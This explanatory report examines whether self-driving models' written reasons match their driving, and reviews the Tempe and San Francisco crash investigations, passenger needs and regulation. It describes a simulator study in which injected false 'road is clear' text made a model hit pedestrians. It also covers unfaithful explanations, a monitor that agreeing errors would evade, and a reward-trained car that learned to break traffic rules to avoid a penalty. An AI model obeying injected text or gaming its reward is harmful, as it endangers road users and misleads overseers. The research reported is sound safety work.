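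The researchers also ran the model with its text suppressed. Averaged over all conditions, the distance between the model's path and the recorded one rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. This is closer to a causal test, because they changed only how much text the model could write. But it suggests only that writing something helps, and the benefit may not depend on what the text says.

### Changing the text and leaving the scene alone

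To test whether the meaning matters, Manalu and colleagues let four models write their texts, edited them, and had the models plan again from the same images. One edit changed the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right. Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Since a model might react to any new wording, the researchers subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

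effect = path change with edited text − path change with paraphrase

Path change is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. For comparison, the researchers also measured it with the cameras blanked.

| Model | Text deleted (m) | Meaningless filler (m) | Decision changed (m) | Cameras blanked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 3.28 |
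| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 2.41 |

ORION is a research model that condenses its reasoning into a single signal for the planner. Its figures come from a different set of recordings.

The meaning of the text Alpamayo 1.5 writes affects the path it plans. Changing the decision in the text had about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, but deleting the text moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. This makes sense if the text usually repeats what the images already show, so that it adds little unless it is false. In an ordinary scene, Alpamayo 1.5 would probably have planned much the same path without its stated reason.

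Deleting Alpamayo-R1's text moved its path 0.219 metres more than paraphrasing the text did, while replacing the text with filler moved the path only 0.027 metres more than paraphrasing did. Priyadershi and Frtunikj's model may therefore have driven worse without text mainly because the text was missing, regardless of its content. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning, and changing ORION's decision had no detectable effect.

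Nguyen and colleagues at Uber reached a similar conclusion about ORION in a driving simulator. They took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it when the road was empty. The distance the model planned to cover in three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. It fell by 0.43 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and by 0.85 metres when they replaced the text with the word "depicts" repeated. Yet in the same study, ORION's text had generally matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did.

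Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the content of the inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made the simulated vehicle travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulation but wrote in the inserted text that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. It still stopped every time for a stationary car that filled the lane. Alpamayo learned from real roads, and simulated images probably influence it less than real ones, so they treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

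The crashes show that when a model's driving depends on the text it writes, a mistaken sentence can cause a collision. ORION is less vulnerable to such mistakes, but its text does not reliably explain its driving.

### Whether training can tie reasons to actions

Both teams generally found that the meaning of the written reasons affected driving less in Alpamayo-R1 than in 1.5. According to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 model that NVIDIA released had only the imitation stage of training, while 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. This supports the view that training can turn a merely plausible explanation into one that affects the driving. However, Nguyen and colleagues report that 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

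In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. Their training method improved faithfulness by 4% over existing methods for aligning text with action, and by 18% over training on path error. The 4% gain is small, perhaps because the existing methods already provide much of the improvement that training can easily achieve.

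Huang and colleagues found that training a model on written reasons improved its planning even when they switched off its text output while it drove. The labels must have changed how the model processes a scene, since it wrote no sentence that could influence the path. A company therefore can't cite better driving as evidence that the displayed sentence is the real reason for the car's behaviour.

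### Changing the scene and watching both outputs

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove an object cited in the model's explanation, such as a truck or a pedestrian. They removed 157 objects cited by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The new explanations no longer cited the missing object, which shows that the models weren't just repeating stock phrases.

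The paths did not always change with the written reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The truck evidently wasn't needed for that path, and neither text explains the path well. Manalu and colleagues do not say how common such cases were.

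Suryana and colleagues asked whether human reasons can change a model's decision. Their test, CARE-Drive, gives a vision-language model a scene in which a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines. The model recommends overtaking or staying behind, first without guidance and then with a prompt that lists human reasons, such as safety and efficiency. The researchers also varied the circumstances, including how soon an oncoming vehicle would arrive, whether another vehicle was waiting behind the car, and how urgent the trip was.

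The listed reasons significantly shifted decisions towards what driving experts recommended, though the models responded to some circumstances more than others. Part of this improvement may come from the design, because the researchers first chose the model and prompting method whose decisions, with the reasons included, best matched the experts'. People also supplied the reasons in this test, and the models only recommended a manoeuvre. A model could respond sensibly to "allow for the passenger's urgency" and still write an explanation that leaves urgency out.

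*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests ten driving models and three general ones on causal questions about traffic scenes. A high score would show that a model can identify causes when asked, but the model could still plan its path without using those answers.

### What passengers and engineers can infer

A passenger who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" on a screen can take it as a hint about what the model has registered. It is weak evidence that the pedestrian caused the slowing, and even weaker evidence that the car would slow for the next pedestrian. The wording also doesn't show when the explanation is unreliable. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo-R1 wrote phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" just as confidently when its images were badly corrupted.

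Engineers can edit a model's written reasons and run it again. They have to repeat this for each model and version, because the results differ so much between Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5. They can also treat a change in the text as a warning of a large change in the car's path. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's study, this caught 79% of large path changes under the mildest noise, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63%, with false alarms in 27%. But these tests compared each corrupted image with a clean one, which a car in fog doesn't have.

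*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a monitor that checks whether the text and the path agree while the car is driving, so it needs no clean image. It could catch a model that writes "stop" but plans to drive on. However, if fog hides the vehicle ahead, the model may write that the road is clear and plan to keep going. The text and the path would then agree, and a monitor that checked only their agreement would raise no alarm.

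## What crash investigations explain

Investigators used data that passengers never see to reconstruct what the software registered from moment to moment in two crashes, one in Tempe, Arizona, and one in San Francisco. A goal in the software explains much of what the San Francisco car did, but no such goal explains why the Tempe car failed to brake.

### What the software registered in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, had an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

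| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
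| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Like IGP2, the software used other road users' goals to help predict what they would do. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal, so it treated them as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object.

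As a hypothetical example, if the software records someone 5 metres from the car's lane and then, half a second later, 4.3 metres from it, it can calculate that they are approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the lane in about three seconds. If it discards the first position, it can't calculate a speed. In Tempe, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it lost the evidence that she was crossing.

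The engineers also did not program the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a marked crossing, a goal any human driver would recognise. The software could still predict such a path from a pedestrian's speed if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber's operators had occasionally encountered people crossing this way, and their training covered it.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule then held back braking for one second. The rule applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After that second, the car would brake if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually.

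Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Braking at the limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres to stop. Immediate braking would not have prevented the collision, but it could have cut the speed at which the car hit her from 39 mph to about 18 mph (√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second). This is a best case, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up.

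### Why no purpose of the car explains the collision

For most of those 5.6 seconds, the car continued along its route because the software predicted nothing in its path. The software's aim of avoiding collisions would explain why the car braked for someone in its path, but it can't explain why the software failed to predict that she would be there. To explain that failure, an investigator needs the changing classifications and the discarded positions.

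The purpose of the one-second delay came from the engineers. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. This worry explains why the delay existed, in the way that Dennett's design stance explains any component by its function, but it doesn't make the collision something the car did for a reason.

The record also shows that the car had begun to slow by 1.5 seconds before impact because its software had planned to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. Someone who saw only the car's speed might wrongly conclude that it was slowing for the woman.

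### What the Safety Board named as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. She had been streaming a video, and looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

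The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety practices contributed to the crash. Five months before it, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. It had no corporate safety plan, and it had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. In Malle's theory, these failings would be part of the causal history of the operator's behaviour, because they help to explain how she came to be watching a video but were not her reason for watching it.

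Several other changes might have prevented the collision. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software. That version classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

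The companies ran these simulations themselves, and Volvo's assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had also made several software changes at once, so its result can't show which change mattered. Even so, a counterfactual test would identify the operator's inattention, the disabled brakes and the software as causes, but it doesn't show which of them to call the probable cause. The NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes, so it concentrated on the people and procedures that should have stopped those mistakes from killing anyone.

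### Why the car in San Francisco pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath.

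Cruise's software was designed to keep the car where it was after some collisions and to pull it over out of traffic after others, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". The software registered a frontal impact as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over.

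A goal and a false belief together explain the car's movement well. The car moved to get out of traffic because it had wrongly registered a side collision. The goal was part of the software's design, and the false belief explains why the car pursued it after hitting a pedestrian. The explanation also supports the prediction that the car would have stayed still if it had registered a frontal collision. Citing only the goal would leave out the error, and citing only the impact with the pedestrian would not explain why the car moved.

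Explaining why the car moved also requires a second false belief. The car was already in the outermost lane, which was an acceptable place to stop, but the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane. This detail comes from a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent says the root cause was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, and calls the map error a contributing factor, but on its account correcting either mistake would apparently have kept the car still.

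The error that led the car to drive on was about the pedestrian's location. Many people would suggest instead that the car didn't know it had hit a person. The software had indeed stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the pull-over, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object the same way as a pedestrian. An observer taking the intentional stance could work out that the car had probably misjudged something, but not what.

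### Where the false belief came from

To locate an impact, Cruise's software looked up where it had been tracking the object just before contact. By then, the woman was so low and so close that the car's laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position therefore didn't match her real one, and the software placed her at the side of the car. No goal explains this step, but engineers had to know about it to prevent a repeat. Cruise updated the collision detection software in response and reported that a car with the update would have stayed still.

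The car stopped after dragging the woman 20 feet because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. An onlooker might wrongly assume that the car stopped because it had recognised her. A side camera had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The stop prevented further harm, but that was not its purpose, as with the car whose motor fails just short of a crossing.

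*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two commissioned reports and draws attention to what the car did before the impact. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Its predictions for her and the other car then became consistent with a collision between them, but its software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path.

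Koopman also disputes that the taxi could do little once the other driver had hit her. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, but it sent the brake command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent still concluded that the taxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, because the first collision came 2.9 seconds before the second. A taxi that recognised the danger then would have had about two seconds to start braking.

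### How far the reports can be trusted

Investigators of both crashes depended on the companies for data. The NTSB is independent, but it built its timeline from recordings that Uber supplied. Exponent worked for Cruise and states that it can't guarantee the accuracy or completeness of what Cruise provided. The published version of its analysis also has long redactions, so outsiders can't check every step. Quinn Emanuel interviewed Cruise's staff but not the regulators who had met them. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included General Motors, and that its report doesn't cover that company's internal discussions.

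Investigators also choose their cases because something went wrong, so their reports can't show how often explanations by belief and goal are right on ordinary journeys. A crash report can still show that a particular explanation is false or leaves out something important, as with the slowing in Tempe.

Investigators also can't tell from one crash how common a fault is. To estimate this, Cruise reviewed past driving and ran simulations. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, looked for a wider pattern in how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of cars encroaching on pedestrians in crossings.

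### Whether "the car wanted to" shifts the blame

Gyevnar and colleagues worry that companies could use explanations by purpose as a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people against their own interests. If Cruise had said that its car "was trying to reach a safe place", the explanation would have matched the goal in the software. But it would also have made the dragging sound like a well-meaning driver's mistake, even though engineers had written the rule for pulling over and the company had put the car on public roads.

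Malle's experiment with explanations of speeding gives this worry some indirect support, but it concerned human behaviour and measured intentionality, not blame. *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) measured blame for hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both did, people blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash resembles the second situation, so a distracted operator may draw attention away from faulty software however the company words its explanation. The experiment did not test the effect of wording. To do so, researchers could describe the San Francisco crash to one group by the car's goal and to another by the tracking error, then ask each group to divide the blame between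 the car, Cruise and the other driver.

Cruise's conduct shows that a company can deflect blame without attributing a goal to its car. Early news stories had left out the human driver who hit the woman first, and Cruise's leaders became preoccupied with correcting them. By the next morning they knew about the dragging, but staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" her, and showing them a video that ended before the pull-over. The road event they emphasised was real, but it explained only the first part of what happened. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, among other failings.

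In its recall filing, by contrast, Cruise described the software as misjudging the collision and treated this as a defect in its own product, affecting 950 vehicles. Describing the error as a misjudgment by the software did not stop Cruise from accepting that it had to fix it. Blame is more likely to shift away from a system's builders when an explanation leaves them out or stops before the part that reflects badly on them.

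### Why responsibility may require reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that holding people responsible for what AI systems do often requires explanations that give reasons. Their concern is responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm but nobody can properly be held responsible. They argue that closing such a gap often requires making a person directly responsible for each decision based on the system's output. People are responsible only for decisions they sufficiently understand, so this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation. Reasons are especially suitable because the person can weigh them against their own, particularly when they disagree with the system.

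If Cruise's car had needed a remote worker's permission to pull over, and had sent the message "Side collision, moving out of traffic", the worker could have checked the video to see whether the collision was from the side. A worker who saw the woman go under the front of the car could have refused, and one who approved the movement without looking would have shared responsibility for it. The error would have been harder to spot in a list of pixel scores.

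In reality, the car moved again without requesting anyone's permission. Koopman notes that remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and argues that it should have needed their permission to move again. In Tempe, a person was in the driver's seat, but the software gave no alert when it began to suppress braking. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any explanation to help.

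Baum and colleagues' argument therefore applies best to decisions that can wait for a person. For faster decisions, responsibility has to rest largely with the people who write and approve the rules in advance. These people need reasons too, such as what pulling over is meant to achieve and what the car must have detected before it does so. But they also need to know the mechanism, because someone who approves a rule for side collisions has to know how the software could mistake a frontal collision for one.

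## Which explanation passengers, engineers and regulators need

The people who approve a car's rules can study them for months, but a passenger whose taxi stops in the middle of a road wants an answer within seconds, and a pedestrian may have even less time. Writers on explainable AI usually match explanations to an audience's expertise rather than to the time it has. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) suggests coarse explanations for users, deeper insight into the model for developers, and general patterns for institutions such as hospitals. Applied to cars, this approach would tell passengers the purpose of the car's behaviour and engineers the mechanism that produced it. That division is plausible, but researchers have mostly assumed it rather than tested it.

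### Whether expertise decides which explanation people want

*Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) found that few papers considered anyone other than lay users and developers, or considered users' different levels of AI knowledge. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) still described the link between people's characteristics and their response to explanations as poorly understood. Gyevnar and colleagues recruited members of the public online to rate explanations of driving, so their results don't show what engineers would prefer.

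*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed giving the same explanation to engineers and to lay riders of self-driving cars. Researchers have since made a similar comparison using robots, with 96 students from a university AI course and 53 people who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only stated each move, and a third displayed the algorithm's scores for its options as unlabelled numbers.

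Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, and their rankings of it did not differ significantly. They disagreed more about the other robots. The students ranked the numbers higher than the lay people did, and many thought the numbers would help them diagnose faults, though few could work out what they meant. Some lay people took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. They also found the plain statements useful for checking that the robot was doing what it said.

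If people who may become engineers like reasons as much as lay people do, expertise does not reliably predict which explanation someone will prefer. The students' trust in the numbers also shows that preference is a poor guide to what engineers need. However, the participants only ranked their impressions, such as how intelligent or friendly each robot seemed, and did not have to repair one. The robot that gave reasons also made jokes, and its reasons came from a program that imitated how a person might think aloud, so they were not a record of the algorithm's calculations.

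It is more useful to start from what each audience has to decide and how quickly.

| Audience | Question | Time available | Suitable explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Why have we stopped, and for how long? | Seconds to minutes | What is ahead, what the car will do, and anything the passenger should do | Moderate for what they want; weak for what helps them decide |
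| Safety drivers | Will the car deal with this, or must I? | A second or two | What the planner has registered and which system is acting | Weak to moderate: a few road cases and some simulator studies |
| Remote operators | What is the car stuck on, and should it move? | Seconds to minutes | What the car has registered and what it proposes to do | Weak: mostly argument |
| Pedestrians and other drivers | Will it let me go first? | A second or two | What the car will do next | Moderate in simulators; weaker on roads |
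| Engineers | What should we change? | Hours to months | The software process and the objective that decided the action | Moderate: documented faults, few comparisons |
| Regulators and courts | Is it safe enough, and who is responsible? | Weeks to years | Recorded data, the software process, and the company's reasons for its design | Good for what they request; weak for which explanation works best |

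### Passengers want to know what is ahead and how long they will wait

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had recently used driverless taxis in China, and the researchers took 22 rides themselves. Most interviewees wanted explanations when something unusual happened, such as hard braking or a long stop. "If it suddenly stops, it should tell me why," said one, who also wanted the car to offer another route if there had been an accident ahead. Another found being alone in a closed space a little frightening, and wanted to know what was happening and in how many minutes the car would move. Some people also wanted to hear about routine manoeuvres such as lane changes.

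These passengers mainly wanted to know what had happened on the road and what the car would do next, which would help them decide whether to wait, change the route or call for help. They could usually guess that the car had stopped to avoid hitting something. The interviewees had used real services, so their answers are more informative than those of people imagining a ride, but they were all under 30.

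One passenger's driverless taxi met another at a turn, and neither moved for ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing "there is a car ahead", which correctly identified the cause of the delay but didn't help the passenger. The passenger suspected that the other taxi was also waiting for the car ahead of it to move, in which case waiting longer would achieve nothing. A better explanation would have been "The two cars are blocking each other, and an operator is helping". Another passenger complained that the car always described the traffic as "a bit complex".

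Many explanations can wait. Hamid and colleagues ran virtual reality rides in which some events happened while passengers were watching a video on a phone. When the drop-off point was blocked, passengers rated a message 20 seconds later as more appropriate than an immediate one (5.00 against 4.05 out of 7) and about equally useful. When the car slowed slightly, they rated silence as more appropriate than an announcement (5.20 against 3.68). The message they rated most useful, at about 5.9, was about an approaching emergency vehicle. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely".

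Surveys often measure something less useful than which explanation would help passengers during a ride. *What's Happening* (2025) asked 30 people questions such as whether an explanation of steering or slowing would increase their trust in the car. Someone can answer yes without knowing which explanation would help them. The researchers also chose people who already knew something about self-driving technology.

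An explanation that passengers understand may still leave them uneasy. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) suggests that passengers may perceive more risk than drivers because they may not understand the car's intentions and cannot intervene. Explanations address only the lack of understanding. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), most passengers found explanations reassuring, but one wanted to take over because the car's decisions and explanations differed from what they would have done.

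Passengers may ask directly about the purpose of the car's behaviour when it doesn't do what they requested. Braoui and colleagues designed their explanations for this situation. A passenger in a hurry can see that the car is going slowly and wants to know what matters more than their request. The explanation "to let someone cross" answers that question.

### A passenger who may have to get out

On one of Deng and He's own rides, the car drove so slowly that the researcher panicked and wanted to stop it and get out, but there was no clearly visible emergency button. The researcher eventually found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service. A remote safety driver then took over and stopped the car, but nobody explained what had gone wrong.

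An explanation by purpose, such as "driving slowly for your safety", would not have been enough for the researcher to decide whether to get out. The researcher was probably safer inside if the car was slowing for a hazard outside, but stopping and leaving could have been sensible if the car had a fault. The researcher needed to know whether the software and sensors were working, which under the usual pairing only engineers would be told.

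A passenger also needs that information in a usable form. One interviewee saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard, didn't know what it meant, and said that a more nervous person might have been quite scared. The message identified the problem but left out the consequences. "A sensor has failed. The car is pulling over. Please stay inside until it stops" would tell the passenger what has happened and what to do. In an emergency, instructions matter more than explanations, and they have to be consistent. Deng and He found that one service's safety video told passengers to press an emergency button to release the door, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice.

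### Safety drivers and remote operators

A safety driver has to decide whether to brake or steer before the car makes a mistake. When Motional's test car stopped for a cyclist, the driver needed to know that the emergency system, not the planner, had braked. Safety drivers therefore need some information about the software, even if they cannot repair it.

They may also benefit from knowing how uncertain the car is. Omeiza and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which an animated heartbeat showed people supervising an automated car how uncertain it was. The animation helped them judge how far to trust the automation and made them more aware of the situation. In another experiment, a display at the edge of the supervisors' vision reduced their workload and improved how they took over control. Neither display gave a purpose or a cause for the car's behaviour. For someone who has only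 a second to act, a warning that the car may be wrong can be more useful than an explanation of why it is turning.

Remote operators often have more time, because the car may already have stopped, but they depend on what it sends them. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) describes remote assistance as a source of extra guidance for its cars. To give good guidance, an operator needs to know what the car has registered and what it is planning, so that they can compare both with the video. The message "Waiting for the vehicle ahead to move" was useless to the passenger in the blocked taxi, but an operator who received it from both taxis could have seen the problem at once and told one of them to reverse.

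Omeiza and colleagues argue that showing operators the car's perception errors could help them recognise when to take over. This is reasonable, but their experiment tested only passengers, who became more anxious when explanations revealed many errors. Information that distresses passengers could still be valuable to operators, since only operators can act on it.

### Pedestrians and other drivers need to know what happens next

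Someone waiting to cross needs to know whether the car will stop, but has little use for the reason. In terms of belief, desire and intention, they need to know the car's intention. If the car is yielding to them, they can go, but if it is slowing for a turn, they should wait until its plan is clear.

Companies and researchers have tried to show pedestrians what the car will do with strips of light, symbols and text on its exterior. In simulators, pedestrians generally decide to cross sooner when a display correctly shows that the car is yielding. But they can come to rely on the display, and may step out when it wrongly shows that the car will stop. On real roads, researchers have hidden a driver in a costume that looks like an empty car seat. Most pedestrians still crossed without difficulty by watching how the car moved, so a display may add little when the car slows early and smoothly.

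Like a spoken message, the display has to report the planner's decision and not just what the car has detected. A message such as "safe to cross" is riskier than "stopping", because a vehicle in the next lane may not stop.

Drivers use signals of intention too. One of Deng and He's interviewees said that people flash their headlights to thank each other and sound the horn briefly before a blind bend, while driverless taxis do neither. Another said that drivers watch for the brake lights ahead to go out and get ready to move, but that driverless taxis wait until the car in front has fully moved off, and other drivers cut in during the delay. In those situations, a small early movement might show the car's intention better than a sign. The interviews don't test this, and the interviewees were speaking as passengers, so their accounts are weak evidence of what other drivers need.

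### An engineer who needs to know which objective won

Engineers have the clearest use for mechanistic explanations. Heat maps revealed the false cues in the charger-detection network, and gradients revealed that the rear camera was unused. Nobody could have found either problem just by knowing that the planner aimed to avoid collisions.

But engineers also write the objectives, and sometimes the fault is there. Braoui and colleagues trained a simulated car by reward to drive in either a fast or a comfortable style. In both styles, the reward includes a term for speed, which depends on the car's speed v and the speed limit v_lim:

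fast: 3 × v / v_lim

comfortable: 1.5 × v / v_lim

The comfortable style also subtracts the square of the jerk, the change in acceleration from one second to the next.

Suppose a car is travelling steadily at 8 metres per second on an empty road where the limit is 10. It can hold its speed or speed up by 1 metre per second. In the fast style, speeding up gains 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 in the next second. In the comfortable style, it gains 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 but incurs a penalty of 1 for jerk, and another penalty of 1 when the car stops accelerating. The gain takes about 13 seconds to offset both penalties, so the comfortable car might stay below the limit near the end of a short street.

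If a passenger asks why the car is going slowly, "to give you a smooth ride" is a good answer. An engineer who wants to fix the problem also needs to know how much the jerk penalty outweighed the speed reward, which a list of input scores would not show.

Braoui and colleagues describe a more serious case from their own development work. They first penalised the car if it failed to brake within fixed distances of a red light or an occupied crossing. The car stopped too early when the distances were long, and when they were shorter it could avoid the penalty and learned to break the rules. They solved this by placing an invisible vehicle at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red or a pedestrian was crossing, so that the car approached the line as if it were following traffic. The original problem lay in how they had written the objective, so an engineer looking only at how the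 network processed its inputs could easily have missed it.

This system's explanations to passengers would not have exposed the problem either. Its language models use the traffic situation, the passenger's request and the chosen action, and the published description does not list the individual reward terms among their inputs. They can give a sensible reason for stopping without identifying which term made the car stop. Explanations by purpose need to be more faithful for engineers than for passengers, because engineers will change the software based on them.

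These cases show what engineers have found useful, but papers are more likely to report explanations that helped with debugging than ones that wasted engineers' time. A fair test would give engineers the same faulty planner with a saliency map, a breakdown of the reward or both, and measure how many faults they found and how long it took.

### What the law requires companies to explain

Regulators decide whether a type of car is safe enough for public roads, and later whether it has a defect. Courts decide who is responsible for particular harms. Both can wait weeks or years for an answer, and both can make companies change what they do. The main rules in force or in preparation in late 2026 mostly require evidence about the whole system and records of incidents, and don't generally require a car to explain each manoeuvre.

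On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted international rules for fully driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must use a safety case to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Motional defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is free of such risk for a given use in a defined environment. According to session notes published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and reports from the road than on pass-or-fail tests.

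The reasons that the rules require are therefore the company's reasons for believing that its cars are safe. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight, according to UN News (2026). One proposed amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would require camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. That would cover the 5.6 seconds in which Uber's software repeatedly reclassified the woman in Tempe, but the images would show only that she was crossing. Investigators also needed the software's classifications. In May 2026, officials were still planning guidance on what "readily accessible" data means, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

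The US federal regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* describes the main conditions as of October 2025. The automated system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact. The crashes covered include those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user.

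NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says the reports give the agency prompt notice of crashes, so that it can respond to those that raise safety concerns. The order requires data, including a written account of what happened, but such an account can leave out why the software acted as it did. Investigators can ask for the reason later. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and the agency planned to replace it with a permanent rule. In May, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* sought approval to reinstate the collection of reports, with changes, for three years.

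**European Union.** The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to keep logs and to make the systems transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Under Article 2, these duties don't apply directly to AI in type-approved vehicles, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a pedestrian can't use it to find out why a car failed to stop.

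Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car for self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act allows the authorities to require information from companies and makes it an offence to give false or misleading information about safety. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without deciding who is to blame. But it doesn't require the car to give passengers the reasons for its behaviour.

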